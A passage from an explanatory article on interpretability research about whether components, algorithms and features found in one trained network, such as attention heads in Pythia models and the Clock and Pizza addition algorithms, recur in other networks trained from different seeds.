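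Someone training another Pythia model could therefore expect a 1-back head and predict roughly when it would form, but they would still have to search the network for it. The correlations are high partly because any two curves that stay low, jump at about the same time and then level off will correlate strongly. The correlations also cover only the best head in each network, so they don't show whether two runs have the same number of such heads. Trott identified the heads by their attention pattern and didn't test whether the models' predictions depend on them.

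### What a claim must generalize over

Trott treats each trained network as a sample of one from a population. The sample has a particular architecture, set of starting weights and body of training data. Before extending a finding to other networks, researchers have to specify which population they mean and in what respect its members should be alike. Trott proposes five respects:

- *Functional*: a component does the same job in each network.
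- *Developmental*: it forms at a similar point in training.
- *Positional*: it sits in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- *Relational*: it interacts with other components in the same way, as when one type of head always supplies information to another.
- *Configurational*: it corresponds to a similar region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only the first, functional agreement, strictly necessary for saying that two components do the same thing. Li and colleagues matched units on this kind of agreement, but compared only the units' responses, not their effects. The retrained sentiment unit predicted sentiment about as well as the original, but its place in the layer was arbitrary and its sign was reversed.

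Trott argues that generalization would still matter even if automated tools soon let researchers examine every new network from scratch, because they would need a way to describe how the results differ from one network to another. A more immediate difficulty is that developers seldom release several seeds of the same model, and the models they do release are not a representative sample because they reflect the developers' own research or commercial interests.

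### One task, several algorithms

An algorithm is an even more abstract description, since many arrangements of units can carry out the same steps. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda tested whether small networks learn the same algorithm for combining the elements of a group. A group is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as turns of a clock hand or the 120 ways of rearranging five cards. The network receives two actions, a and b, and has to name the combined action ab.

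They concluded that the networks write each action as a matrix ρ, chosen so that multiplying matrices combines the actions:

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score, the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the action that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Networks with several architectures, trained on several groups, used this method. But a group usually allows several sets of matrices, and which sets a network learned, and in what order, varied from run to run.

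This variation is enough to stop unit labels from carrying over. For addition on a clock with 113 hours, the matrices can turn the hand at any of 56 speeds. If each run picked five speeds at random, two runs would share fewer than one speed on average. A unit that tracks the hand at speed 14 in one network would usually have no counterpart in the other, even though both networks used the same algorithm.

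Even the algorithm can differ. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, also from 2023, Zhong, Liu, Tegmark and Andreas found two ways in which networks add numbers on a clock. The *Clock* algorithm adds the angles of the two hands by multiplying their sines and cosines:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The *Pizza* algorithm starts from the midpoint between the tips of the two hands. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2, and the midpoint of 5 and 9 lies toward 7. 3 and 11 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies toward 1, on the same line through the center. This line identifies the sum, because doubling either 7 or 1 gives 2. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 4 and 10, whose midpoint is the center itself. When a midpoint lies near the center, a network can use hands that turn at other speeds.

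Small changes to the architecture's settings or the starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks used several at once. Two networks can therefore give the same answers by different steps, so it is risky to infer an algorithm from good performance alone, even on a task this simple. But these are tiny networks with exact tasks, and nobody knows how often large language models trained from different seeds differ in the same way. In the one naming task that Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed through Pythia's training, the steps stayed the same while the individual heads that carried them out changed.

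### More agreement, less location

Coarser descriptions carry over more often because they leave more open and so are true of more networks. "The network predicts text well" is true of almost every language model but doesn't help researchers find anything. "Some head attends to the previous token" is more useful because researchers can quickly test every head for it. "Two layers have similar geometry" narrows the search to a layer. A label on a unit narrows it furthest, to a single unit, but only 1.3% of GPT-2 medium's units, the ones Gurnee and colleagues called universal, had a close counterpart across seeds.

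SAE features are about as specific as unit labels, and their reported recurrence rates are much higher, but the rates aren't directly comparable. The 30% and 42% for features come from networks that never changed, whereas the 1.3% for units comes from retrained ones. McCann's 15% to 51% comes from retrained networks, but it depends on fitting a rotation first and doesn't subtract a chance baseline. To find out which recur more, researchers would need to apply one criterion to units and features from the same pair of runs.

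As long as the network stays fixed, units have an advantage over SAE features because their labels don't depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. This is another reason to return to units in models where most of them are interpretable. After retraining, a coarse description can still help researchers find a part of the new network that does the same job.
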